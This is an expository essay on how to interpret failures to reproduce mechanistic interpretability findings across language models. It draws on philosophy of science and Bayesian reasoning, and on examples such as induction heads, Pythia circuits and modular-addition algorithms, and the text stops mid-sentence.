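# Why a failed transfer of an interpretability finding is hard to interpret

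## What it means for a finding about one model to transfer to another

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which internal parts of a trained neural network, usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, produce a given behaviour, and how. Most of their results come from one model or a few related ones. When other researchers look for the same thing in a different model, they sometimes don't find it. The failure may come from a real difference between the models, but it may also come from the way either team worked.

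### Inside a language model

Most people asked to predict the next word after "red blue green red blue" would guess "green", because "green" followed "blue" the last time. Many language models make the same guess.

To get there, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. After the last layer it converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular text are its *activations*. Each layer adds its result to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

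$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what that layer's feed-forward block adds, working on each position separately. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed to the result.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one and copies over a transformed version of the information there. In the colour example, two heads work together. An early previous-token head adds information to each position about the word before it, so the position of "green" carries the information "came after blue". A later induction head, acting at the final "blue", puts most of its weight on the position with that information and raises the probability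 of "green". Elhage and colleagues worked this out in 2021 in a model with two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Larger models also have such heads, though Barez and colleagues note that the full mechanism there is more complex.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers who want to know what a model's activations represent look for *features* instead. These are directions in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as "colour word". A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that finds features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation from only a few of them. A *transcoder* learns a similar dictionary, but it predicts a model component's output from its input, so its entries describe a step in the computation. Researchers have to train either tool afresh for every model, and neither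 reproduces the model perfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that carries out a particular task. The previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit.

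The remaining tools change the model while it runs. In *steering*, a researcher adds a direction to the activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the *steering vector* and $\alpha$ sets its strength. With a vector for "animal", the colour list might continue with "horse". In *ablation*, the researcher knocks out a component by setting its output to zero or to an average value. In *patching*, the replacement comes from a run on another text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, illustrate it with two prompts, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in": an activation from the Paris run, placed into the Rome run, flips the answer from Italy to France. The score in either case is the difference the replacement makes,

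$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{altered run})$$

where $M$ is some measure of the output, for instance the probability of "green".

### What a finding consists of

Suppose a team ablates a model's attention heads one at a time. Ablating head 5 in layer 3 lowers the probability of the correct next word, "green", from 0.9 to 0.1, which gives the head a score of 0.8. No other head has much effect. The team's *finding* has three parts: a claim (this head copies the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared), a method (zero ablation on lists of repeated words, scored by the drop in probability) and a model. Testing the finding on another model requires knowing all three.

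The same wording can mean different things depending on how the evidence was gathered. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If some activations in a layer predict refusal, that shows only that one can read refusal off that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding would hold up against new kinds of attack. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, they judged that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and not to unreliable results, which seems fair. But a second team that tests the stronger reading in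 a new model is testing something the first team never showed.

Whether two models share a circuit depends on how the circuits are compared, so the same data can be reported as a successful transfer or a failed one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a version in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance, when compared by the connections between components, but they overlapped a lot when compared by which attention heads ranked in the top ten. Much of that agreement came from a fixed rule for breaking ties between equally scored heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

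The word "model" also needs a definition. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. By that definition, two networks with the same architecture and training data are different models if they started from different random parameters.

### Narrow and broad wordings

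The team with the colour lists can report its result as "head 5 in layer 3 copies the word that came next last time" or as "some head copies the word that came next last time". Write $s_{\ell,h}$ for the score of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\tau$ for the smallest score that counts as an effect. The narrow wording requires

$$s_{3,5} \geq \tau$$

and the broad one requires only

$$\max_{\ell,h}\, s_{\ell,h} \geq \tau.$$

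In a second model, ablating head 5 in layer 3 may have no effect, while ablating head 2 in layer 6 eliminates the prediction. In the same experiment, the narrow claim that the prediction depends on head 5 in layer 3 would then fail, but the broad claim that it depends on some attention head would hold.

It is not surprising when a narrow claim about a specific numbered head fails in another model. As Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models), so there is no reason for head 5 to do the same job in two models. The head's function could carry over, or perhaps its rough depth, the point in training at which it appears, its links to other heads or its geometry.

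One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that has occurred only once. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges and colleagues, followed this circuit through the training of models from Pythia, a family of openly published language models in several sizes. They worked out the algorithm at the end of training, devised measures of whether a model was still running it, and applied those measures to earlier snapshots. Individual attention heads joined and left the circuit during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. The measures were also high in larger Pythia models. One difference in the parts was that the circuit in Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) had no duplicate-token heads, which pick out earlier occurrences of the current word, while circuits in other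 Pythia models did.

A claim about particular heads would have failed to transfer between two snapshots of one training run. The claim that "the circuit uses duplicate-token heads" would have failed to transfer from a larger Pythia model to Pythia-160M, but the claim that "the models solve the task with much the same algorithm" would have transferred. An abstract could reasonably make any of these three claims.

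The broad wording, "some head does X," is not always the better choice, because a broad claim is easier to satisfy, including by accident. Sheng and Fu's main models have 1,024 heads (8 layers of 128), and the highest of 1,024 noisy scores can look like an effect even if no head does X. The broad claim is only worth testing if the team has said beforehand what counts as doing X and how large the effect must be.

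### Which tests are transfer attempts

People use "replication" for at least three activities. One is rerunning the original code on the original model, which catches bugs and chance results. This is more than a formality because, according to Barez and colleagues, many interpretability techniques vary a lot with seemingly irrelevant factors.

Researchers can also study the original model with a new method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A later study concluded that both were partly right, and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare directly. A difference in method can therefore make findings about a single mechanism appear to contradict each other.

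A *transfer attempt* tests whether a finding from one model, the *original model*, also holds in a different model, the *target model*. The closest possible target differs from the original only in its random starting numbers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads in the tiny Pythia-14M help it tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, raises the question of whether a result should carry over even that far. It repeats its experiments on versions of Pythia-14M with other random starts, and its full set of analyses on the much larger Pythia-410M. Both are transfer attempts by the definition used here, although many researchers would call the repeats on other versions of Pythia-14M a robustness check.

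Testing whether a finding transfers also differs from showing that a *method* works on a new kind of model, a distinction Sharkey and colleagues make. Researchers have applied several interpretability methods from transformers to state space models, a rival architecture, but that does not establish whether the conclusions transfer too. For example, a sparse autoencoder will produce a dictionary for almost any model it is trained on, but the dictionary may not contain the feature that another team reported.

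One reason to test whether findings transfer is that the evidence comes from so few kinds of model. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of mechanistic work as of January 2025 had covered just three model families: image models built on convolutional networks, text models based on Google's BERT, and text models based on GPT. Researchers who generalise from these rely on the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of it. In the weak form, models converge on similar algorithms, which is supported by circuits that recur across models. In the strong form, their internal representations also converge, but the evidence for this is thinner and rests mostly on similarity measures that recent work has found fragile. If only the weak form is true, even a complete account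 of one model might not carry over to another. This is a practical problem for anyone who hopes to use a finding to monitor or control a deployed system, because a steering vector that works in the laboratory's model is of little use if the deployed model does not respond to its counterpart.

The other reason is that some findings concern closed models, whose developers let customers see outputs but keep the weights and activations private. Only OpenAI can rerun the GPT-4 dictionary experiment, for example. The best outsiders can do is train a dictionary on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and see whether they find something similar. Outside checks of findings about closed models are therefore always transfer attempts.

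A *failed transfer* is a transfer attempt that does not show the effect expected from the finding. The term leaves the cause open because every such test also depends on *auxiliary hypotheses*, which are assumptions other than the claim being tested that must hold for the result to be evidence about that claim. A failed transfer has four possible explanations. In a *model difference*, the finding is true of the original model but false of the target model. In a *method mismatch*, it is true of both models, but the procedure used on the target model could not show it. In a *tuning asymmetry*, the original team searched more settings, prompts or examples than the team that attempted the transfer. If the original result was an *artifact*, it was produced by the method, the data or chance rather than by the mechanism that the original team described.

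## Why a failed test does not say which assumption was wrong

Suppose a second team searches a different model for the copying head from the colour lists. It ablates the attention heads one at a time, as the original team did, and counts a drop of at least 0.5 in the probability of the correct next word as an effect. Every ablation produces a drop well below 0.5.

The second team had expected to find one, but the original claim was only part of the reason. It had also assumed that the two models do this task in the same way, that ablation would expose a copying head if there was one, that its lists and settings were good enough, and that a given drop in probability means the same in both models. Let

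- $C$ stand for "the claim is true of the original model",
- $E$ for "if the claim is true of the original model, it is also true of the target model",
- $T$ for "the tool reads the target model correctly",
- $S$ for "the settings are adequate",
- $K$ for "the scores from the two models are comparable",

and $O$ for the expected effect. The prediction was

$$(C \land E \land T \land S \land K) \rightarrow O$$

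where $\land$ means "and". Since $O$ did not happen, at least one of the five is false:

$$\neg C \lor \neg E \lor \neg T \lor \neg S \lor \neg K$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". Logic goes no further than that. Each of the four explanations of a failed transfer denies a different part of the conjunction.

| Explanation | Denies | What might have happened with the colour lists |
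|---|---|---|
| Artifact | $C$ | Setting the head's output to zero upset the original model in a general way, and the drop had nothing to do with copying |
| Model difference | $E$ | The target model predicts "green" without a copying head |
| Method mismatch | $T$ or $K$ | Two heads do the copying, and each makes up for the loss of the other ($T$); or the target model gives "green" a probability of only 0.3 to begin with, so no ablation can lower it by 0.5 ($K$) |
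| Tuning asymmetry | $S$ | The original team tried twenty kinds of list before it found one that worked, and the second team tried one |

The second team ran no experiments on the original model, so its result is evidence about $C$ only through $E$. If someone never expected the two models to resemble each other, the result gives them little reason to doubt the original finding.

### Duhem's problem

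The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906), using an example from optics. Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener calculated that, if this were true, light and dark bands should appear when a certain beam met its own reflection. He saw no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposal by assuming that brightness depends on potential energy instead. In the terms used above, Poincaré blamed $K$, the scoring. Duhem concluded that a physicist always tests a whole group of hypotheses together, and that when the prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one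 should be changed".

Duhem thought the problem was much milder in physiology than in physics. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement can cut one and see whether the animal loses movement but keeps sensation. Ablating an attention head resembles cutting a nerve, but interpretability still has the problem, as shown by the two heads that can each make up for the loss of the other. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, argues that Duhem was wrong to separate physics from physiology in this way, because some laws of physics can be tested nearly on their own and physiology no doubt has hypotheses that cannot.

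In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He held that people can keep any statement if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Gillies accepts this as a point of pure logic but objects to the idea that every test is a test of all of science. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. A transfer attempt likewise relies on a long but finite list of assumptions.

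The more conditions a test depends on, the less likely it is that all of them hold. If each of the five conditions above had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Spescha (2026), in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, points out that the risk of a false auxiliary hypothesis grows with the number of hypotheses, but argues that whether researchers can test them separately matters more. Experiments in particle physics rest on an enormous number of auxiliary hypotheses, yet physicists agree on the results because they can build up and check their equipment piece by piece. Social scientists who analyse existing datasets often face several ways of processing the data that seem equally reasonable, and they cannot find out which is right.

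Interpretability researchers make many free choices about prompts, layers, thresholds and scores, but they can also intervene in the system they study and rerun it as often as they like. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a living patient from the outside, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and look at each wheel. An interpretability researcher with access to a model's weights can sometimes examine its parts separately, as the watchmaker does.

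### Rescuing a claim after a failure

In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier blamed an auxiliary hypothesis, the number of planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from that spot. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and Leverrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, closer to the sun. Nobody could find it, and the fault turned out to lie in Newton's theory. According to Gillies, the measured discrepancy was about 41 seconds of arc per century, give or take 2, and Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's in 1915, gave just under 43.

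The two anomalies looked much alike when astronomers first found them, but following up the proposed explanations led to different results. The philosopher Imre Lakatos based a test on this difference, which Rubin (2025) describes in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy*. Lakatos judged a series of theories, each a repaired version of the last. The series is *progressive* if the repairs account for the old failures and also make new predictions, some of which come true. It is *degenerating* if the repairs only account for the failures. The Neptune hypothesis passes this test. The Vulcan hypothesis was also reasonable, since it predicted something astronomers could look for, but its prediction failed.

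Suppose the original team explains the failed transfer by saying that two heads in the target model each compensate when the other is ablated. If so, ablating both at once should greatly lower the probability of "green", even though ablating either alone does not. Anyone with the model can test this in an afternoon. Suppose instead that the team says the target model must have learned the task differently because of its training data, but doesn't say which data or what else they would have changed. This might be true, but so far it only protects the finding, because it gives no prediction to test.

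Critics of a finding should meet the same standard. The claim that the original result was an artifact could explain any failed transfer, so critics also need to say how the artifact arose and make a prediction that can be tested. For instance, they might predict that the effect in the original model will vanish if researchers replace the head's output with its average value instead of zero.

Lakatos also advised anyone who wants to show that nothing else interfered with a test to suppose that a specific factor did, and then test for it. If several such factors are tested and none turns out to have interfered, the assumption that nothing did is much better supported. *A falsificationist treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2023) turns this idea into a procedure for planning a series of replications.

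### The experimenters' regress

All of this assumes that people can recognise a competent test. The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that they always can. In the 1970s he followed a dispute among physicists over Joseph Weber, who had reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing. Whether those detectors were good depended on whether there were waves of that strength to detect, which was what the physicists disagreed about. Collins called this circular problem the *experimenters' regress*, in which people judge a test by whether it gives the right result while the right result is itself in dispute.

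This circle does not arise when everyone agrees on what success looks like. Collins had also studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser, and they knew they had succeeded when the laser worked. *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* (Earp and Trafimow, 2015) reports Collins's conclusion that physicists were more likely to settle disputed results by negotiating over who counted as a competent experimenter than by looking at the experiments themselves. Part of the difficulty is that experimental skill often includes things nobody has written down.

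Steering gives an example of the regress. A vector $v$ added with strength $\alpha$ usually does nothing if $\alpha$ is too small and produces gibberish if it is too large. The original team will have settled on a strength at which the effect appeared. If the second team tries ten strengths on the target model and sees nothing, the original team can reply that the right strength lay between two of the ten. The only sign that the second team missed it is that the effect did not appear. The second team therefore needs a way to judge its procedure that does not depend on the disputed effect. It could use a positive control, in which it steers the same model, by the same procedure, towards a concept that everyone agrees the model responds to. This helps only as far as the two concepts are alike, because a procedure that can make a model talk about horses may still be unable to change something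 subtler.

### Some explanations are more probable than others

Logic alone does not show which assumption made a prediction fail, but it does not follow that every assumption is equally likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the term *holist underdetermination* for cases where a failed prediction leaves open how to respond because hypotheses cannot be tested in isolation. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that claims of underdetermination are either true but harmless or dramatic but false.

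Duhem held that scientists need what he called good sense as well as logic. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the theory that light consists of particles for years, patching it whenever it ran into trouble. Together with other assumptions, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite, Biot gave the theory up. Duhem said that logic did not force him to, but that holding out any longer would have been unreasonable. Ivanova notes in *Duhem and Holism* (2021) that Duhem offered no rule for when to give up a theory and when to blame an assumption. Gillies thinks the idea of good sense is correct but calls it more of a starting point than a solution, and adds that Duhem himself picked the losing side in almost every scientific controversy he entered.

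Probability theory does a bit better. It does not supply the good sense, but it shows what follows from a set of judgements once somebody has made them. For explanations $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ and a failed test $F$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(H_i \mid F) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(F \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(F \mid H_j)}$$

Here $P(H_i)$ is the *prior*, how probable the explanation was before the test, and $P(F \mid H_i)$ is how probable the failure would be if that explanation were true. The left side is the *posterior*, the explanation's probability after the failure.

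Take some invented but not unreasonable numbers. Before the transfer attempt, someone gives a probability of 0.15 to the original finding being an artifact, 0.25 to its being true of the original model only, and 0.60 to its being true of both. If it is not true of the target model, the test fails with probability 0.95, leaving a 5% chance of seeing an effect by accident. If it is true of both models, the test still fails with probability 0.40: 0.20 because the method does not suit the target model and 0.20 because the second team searches too little. The overall probability of failure is then

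$$0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.62$$

Dividing each part by this total gives the probability of each explanation after a failure: 0.23 for an artifact, 0.38 for a model difference, 0.19 for method mismatch and 0.19 for too little search (these sum to 0.99 because of rounding). No explanation reaches 0.5. The probability that the finding was real in the original model falls only from 0.85 to 0.77.

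These results depend heavily on the priors. The table changes the prior for an artifact and keeps everything else in proportion.

| | Artifact prior 0.05 | Artifact prior 0.15 | Artifact prior 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact, after the failure | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Model difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Method mismatch | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Too little search | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Finding real in the original: before, after | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.77 | 0.60, 0.47 |

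Two people can reason correctly from the same failed transfer and reach opposite conclusions. One thinks the original finding is almost certainly sound, and the other thinks it is more likely than not an artifact. Their disagreement comes from the original evidence, so they would do better to argue about that than about the failed transfer.

A better test of the target model would do little to show which assumption was wrong. Suppose the second team improves its procedure until it would miss a real effect only 5% of the time instead of 40%. A failure would then make it about 93% probable that the claim is false of the target model. That 93% consists of 35 points for an artifact and 58 for a model difference, the same ratio of three to five as before the test. The ratio stays the same because a failure is equally likely under either explanation. Changing it requires a different kind of evidence,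 most obviously from the original model.

### How the blame divides

In 1979 the philosopher of science Jon Dorling showed that a failed prediction can greatly reduce confidence in one assumption while barely affecting another. His example was a discrepancy found in 1853 by the astronomer John Couch Adams, who calculated that Newton's theory accounted for only about half of a gradual speeding-up in the moon's motion. The calculation assumed that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides a prior of 0.6. After he updated on the discrepancy, the theory was still at about 0.90, while the assumption had dropped to 0.003. The modest difference in priors explains part of this result, but the main reason is that no plausible rival to Newton's theory predicted the observed figure, whereas Newton's theory with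 strong tidal friction could account for it.

Michael Strevens derived a general formula in 2001. Let $h$ be the main hypothesis and $a$ all the auxiliary hypotheses together. If one learns only that $h$ and $a$ are not both true, then

$$P(h \mid \neg(h \land a)) = P(h)\,\frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(h)\,P(a \mid h)}$$

The more one trusted the auxiliary hypotheses, the more a failure counts against $h$. In the example, $h$ is "the finding is real in the original model", with a prior of 0.85, and $a$ is everything else the test needs to succeed. The probability of $a$ given $h$ is only 0.42, so the formula gives a posterior of 0.77 for $h$, matching the full calculation. If that probability had been 0.8, the posterior would have been 0.53. A failure in a near-identical model, tested with the original team's own code, should therefore worry that team far more than a failure in a distant model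 tested with new tools.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks. A real experiment gives more information than that something in the conjunction was false. With a threshold of 0.5, the second team would report a failure whether its best head lowered the probability of "green" by 0.4 or not at all. But a drop of 0.4 fits poor settings or scores that are not comparable much better than it fits an artifact, and recording only "failed" loses this information. The objection seems right, so the actual scores from a failed transfer are worth publishing.

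Earp and Trafimow use a version of the theorem that compares just two possibilities, that the original result is true and that it is not. One multiplies the prior odds by the ratio

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{true})}{P(F \mid \text{not true})}$$

which gets smaller as the replication gets better. They imagine an admirer of the original researcher who starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the result. One failed replication with a ratio of 0.5 brings the odds to 25 to 1, so the admirer is still nearly certain. After ten failures with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds are 0.54 to 1, and the admirer now thinks the result is probably false. In the transfer example the ratio is 0.59, and the odds that the finding was real in the original go from 5.7 to 3.4.

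Multiplying the ratios like this is safe only if the failures are independent, given whether the finding is real. Ten teams that test ten different models, each with separately built tools, might come close to this. But if they all use the same unsuitable sparse autoencoder on the same target model, they have in effect run one test. Once the first team's test has failed, the others are bound to fail whether or not the finding is real, so their ratios are all close to 1.

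Rubin objects that, on Lakatos's view, scientists may shield the core of a theory from failures for a time by blaming auxiliary hypotheses, so repeated failed replications should lower confidence in the wider research programme and not in the core theory. This may describe how physicists treated Newton's theory, but it is harder to apply to a claim that one attention head in one model copies words. Such a claim usually lacks the long record of successful predictions that would justify protecting it. Earp and Trafimow's view that confidence should fall gradually as failed replications accumulate seems the better guide here.

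Still, someone who keeps believing a finding after a failed transfer may be reasoning well. Gershman (2019) points out that people can resist contrary evidence while updating rationally, if they had good reason to trust the theory more than the auxiliary hypotheses. In an earlier comment on replication, Alex Holcombe and Gershman recommended the Bayesian approach as a principled way to account for differences between an original experiment and its replication, but warned that it would not entirely solve the problem. The formula requires a probability for each way a test could go wrong, and in interpretability people mostly have to guess those probabilities.

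More than one of these explanations can be true at once, although the example has so far assumed that only one can. Suppose the method has a 22.5% chance of being unsuitable for the target model, whether or not the effect exists there, and the second team has an independent 22.5% chance of searching too little. When the finding is true of both models, the test still fails about 40% of the time, as before. After a failure, the probability that the method was unsuitable rises to about 36%. But in well over a third of the cases where the method was unsuitable, the target model had no effect to find, because the models differ or the original finding was an artifact. In some of the others, the second team had also searched too little. So if the team repairs its method and still finds nothing, it cannot conclude that the original method was suitable.

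## When the two models really differ

Suppose the second team is right, and its target model completes the colour lists without a copying head. The model might instead detect that the list repeats every three words and use that to predict the next word. This is only a guess so far, because the team looked for one mechanism and didn't find it, which would also happen if its tool had failed. Positive evidence of a difference would be a second mechanism, found in the target model, and a test on which the two mechanisms should produce different behaviour. Lists with no fixed period would provide such a test. After "red blue green pink white blue", a copying head still raises the probability of "green", but a model that relies on the period has no repeating pattern to use.

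One such difference is in the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit includes copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words already in the text. In GPT-2 small, where researchers first described the circuit, these heads suppress "Mary", the right answer, and make the model worse at the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that in the Pythia models they suppress "John" instead, which helps. By the layers where the heads act, Pythia already gives both names a high probability, and the heads suppress the name that has appeared more often. A team that expected ablating the heads to improve Pythia's answers would have seen them get worse, and could have traced the result to this difference between the models.

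### Five ways in which two models can match

Trott proposes five *axes of correspondence* along which a finding might carry over. The idea comes from neuroscience, where no two brains are alike and researchers compare cells by properties such as connections, gene expression and development.

| Axis | What has to match | For the copying head |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | In each model, ablating some head lowers the probability of "green" |
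| Developmental | When it appears in training | The head forms after about the same amount of text |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | The head sits about halfway up |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | The head relies on an earlier previous-token head |
| Configurational | Its geometry | The head's weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

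Trott thinks the functional axis is probably the only one on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. Matches on the other axes are further grounds for calling them the same. Induction heads in different models match well on the first four axes, at least if position means relative depth. According to *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a blog post about the paper, Trott knows of no study that has compared them on the fifth.

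To try the scheme out, Trott measured when and where previous-token heads appear in four sizes of Pythia (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each size comes in nine versions that differ in their random *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, including the model's starting weights. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through every version at 16 points in training and computed for each head

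$$\text{score} = \frac{u_2 + u_3 + \dots + u_n}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $u_t$ is the weight that the head, working at position $t$, gives to the position just before. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared at around training step 1,000, when the models had seen about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. The larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The layer where the heads formed was much less regular. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the head tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

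The timing result is solid, but the early snapshots come at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so two versions whose heads formed a few hundred steps apart can look identical. The positional result is weaker because it changed when Trott scored the heads in another way, while the timing result did not. Trott also ran no ablations, so the experiment shows that the heads attend to the previous token but leaves open the functional question of whether the models use that information in the same way.

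*Start Making Sense(s)* examines Pythia-14M in finer detail, using 154 snapshots of each of the nine versions. It tracks attention from an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb", to the preceding word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". In every version, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head responsible was in layer 3 in roughly half the versions and in layer 4 in the rest. This result isn't entirely independent of Trott's, because one of the two main heads in the standard Pythia-14M attends mostly to whatever word comes just before the noun. The two studies may therefore have partly followed the same heads.

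A transfer attempt can therefore fail on one axis and succeed on another. A team that found the head in layer 3 of one version and looked only in layer 3 of another would miss it about half the time, although both versions have such a head and acquired it at about the same point in training. Experiments across seeds also help estimate the probability that a claim true of one model is true of the next, which people otherwise have to guess. That probability is about a half for "the head is in layer 3", even between models that differ only in their seed, and close to one for "such a head forms by step 2,000".

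Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who average over seeds have already decided to treat the details of each seed as noise. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how language models work in general, but someone who wants to switch off a head in one deployed model needs to know which layer it is in.

### Size, data and stage of training

Larger models may use more components for the same task. Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

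This can shrink an effect until a transfer attempt misses it. *Start Making Sense(s)* scores a model by how well its internal distances between two uses of a word match people's ratings of how related the uses are. Disabling two heads in Pythia-14M lowered its score by about a fifth on average over training, compared with disabling control heads. Disabling six heads in Pythia-410M lowered its score by less than a hundredth, and had no effect in the layer where that model scored best. Someone who had tested only that layer would have reported a failed transfer. But the larger model has 384 heads and the smaller one 24, so the six heads were under 2% of the total and the two heads were 8%. The larger model also had heads that attended to the deciding word whether it was a noun or a verb, which no head in the smaller model did reliably. Both facts could be real differences between the models,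 but the drop in score also reflects how many heads the researchers chose to disable.

Training data can change what a model learns even when everything else stays fixed. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Qin and colleagues varied the complexity of the training sentences and found that it determined whether models learned hierarchical rules of grammar or surface shortcuts. They also note that disclosed training data is often at least 90% English, so a claim about "language models" may apply only to models trained mostly on English. But different data does not always produce different mechanisms. Trott cites work that found similar circuit structures in models trained on different languages.

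A model also differs from its earlier checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues tracked a head that copied the right name into the answer. It began doing this after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training, but the model could still solve the task. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", faded near the end of training just as a head six layers later took over. Developers train most assistants further after this stage, which could change their circuits again.

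As the first section described, the overall algorithm for the name task survived these changes and was much the same in larger models. Tigges and colleagues based this on simple tasks in one model family and warned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of solutions. More recent work has found variety within single models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracts a circuit for each of several variants of one task, such as sentences with three people instead of two, and tests whether the circuit for one variant reproduces the model's behaviour on another. The circuit did so in fewer than half of the pairs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. Changing the inputs produced circuits with different parts, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable.

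The two results may differ only because the tasks and inputs differed. Changing the prompts within one model can produce what looks like a difference between models. If a team finds that the circuits in the original and target models overlap by 40%, it needs to know how much two circuits from the original model overlap when only the prompts change.

### The clock and the pizza

The most detailed evidence of a real difference comes from small networks that learn addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at ten and lasts three hours ends at one. Addition modulo 59 works the same way on a clock with 59 hours, so $50 + 20 = 11$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on this task and studied those that arrange the 59 numbers in circles. On each circle, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. A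 network typically uses several circles with different $k$.

Nanda and colleagues had earlier described an algorithm, the *clock*, that adds the two angles. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$, and attention makes this possible.

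Zhong and colleagues also trained networks in which they had fixed every attention weight at the same value. These networks appeared to use another algorithm, the *pizza*, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The line from the centre through this point gives the sum. The feed-forward block then doubles the angle, which leads to the score

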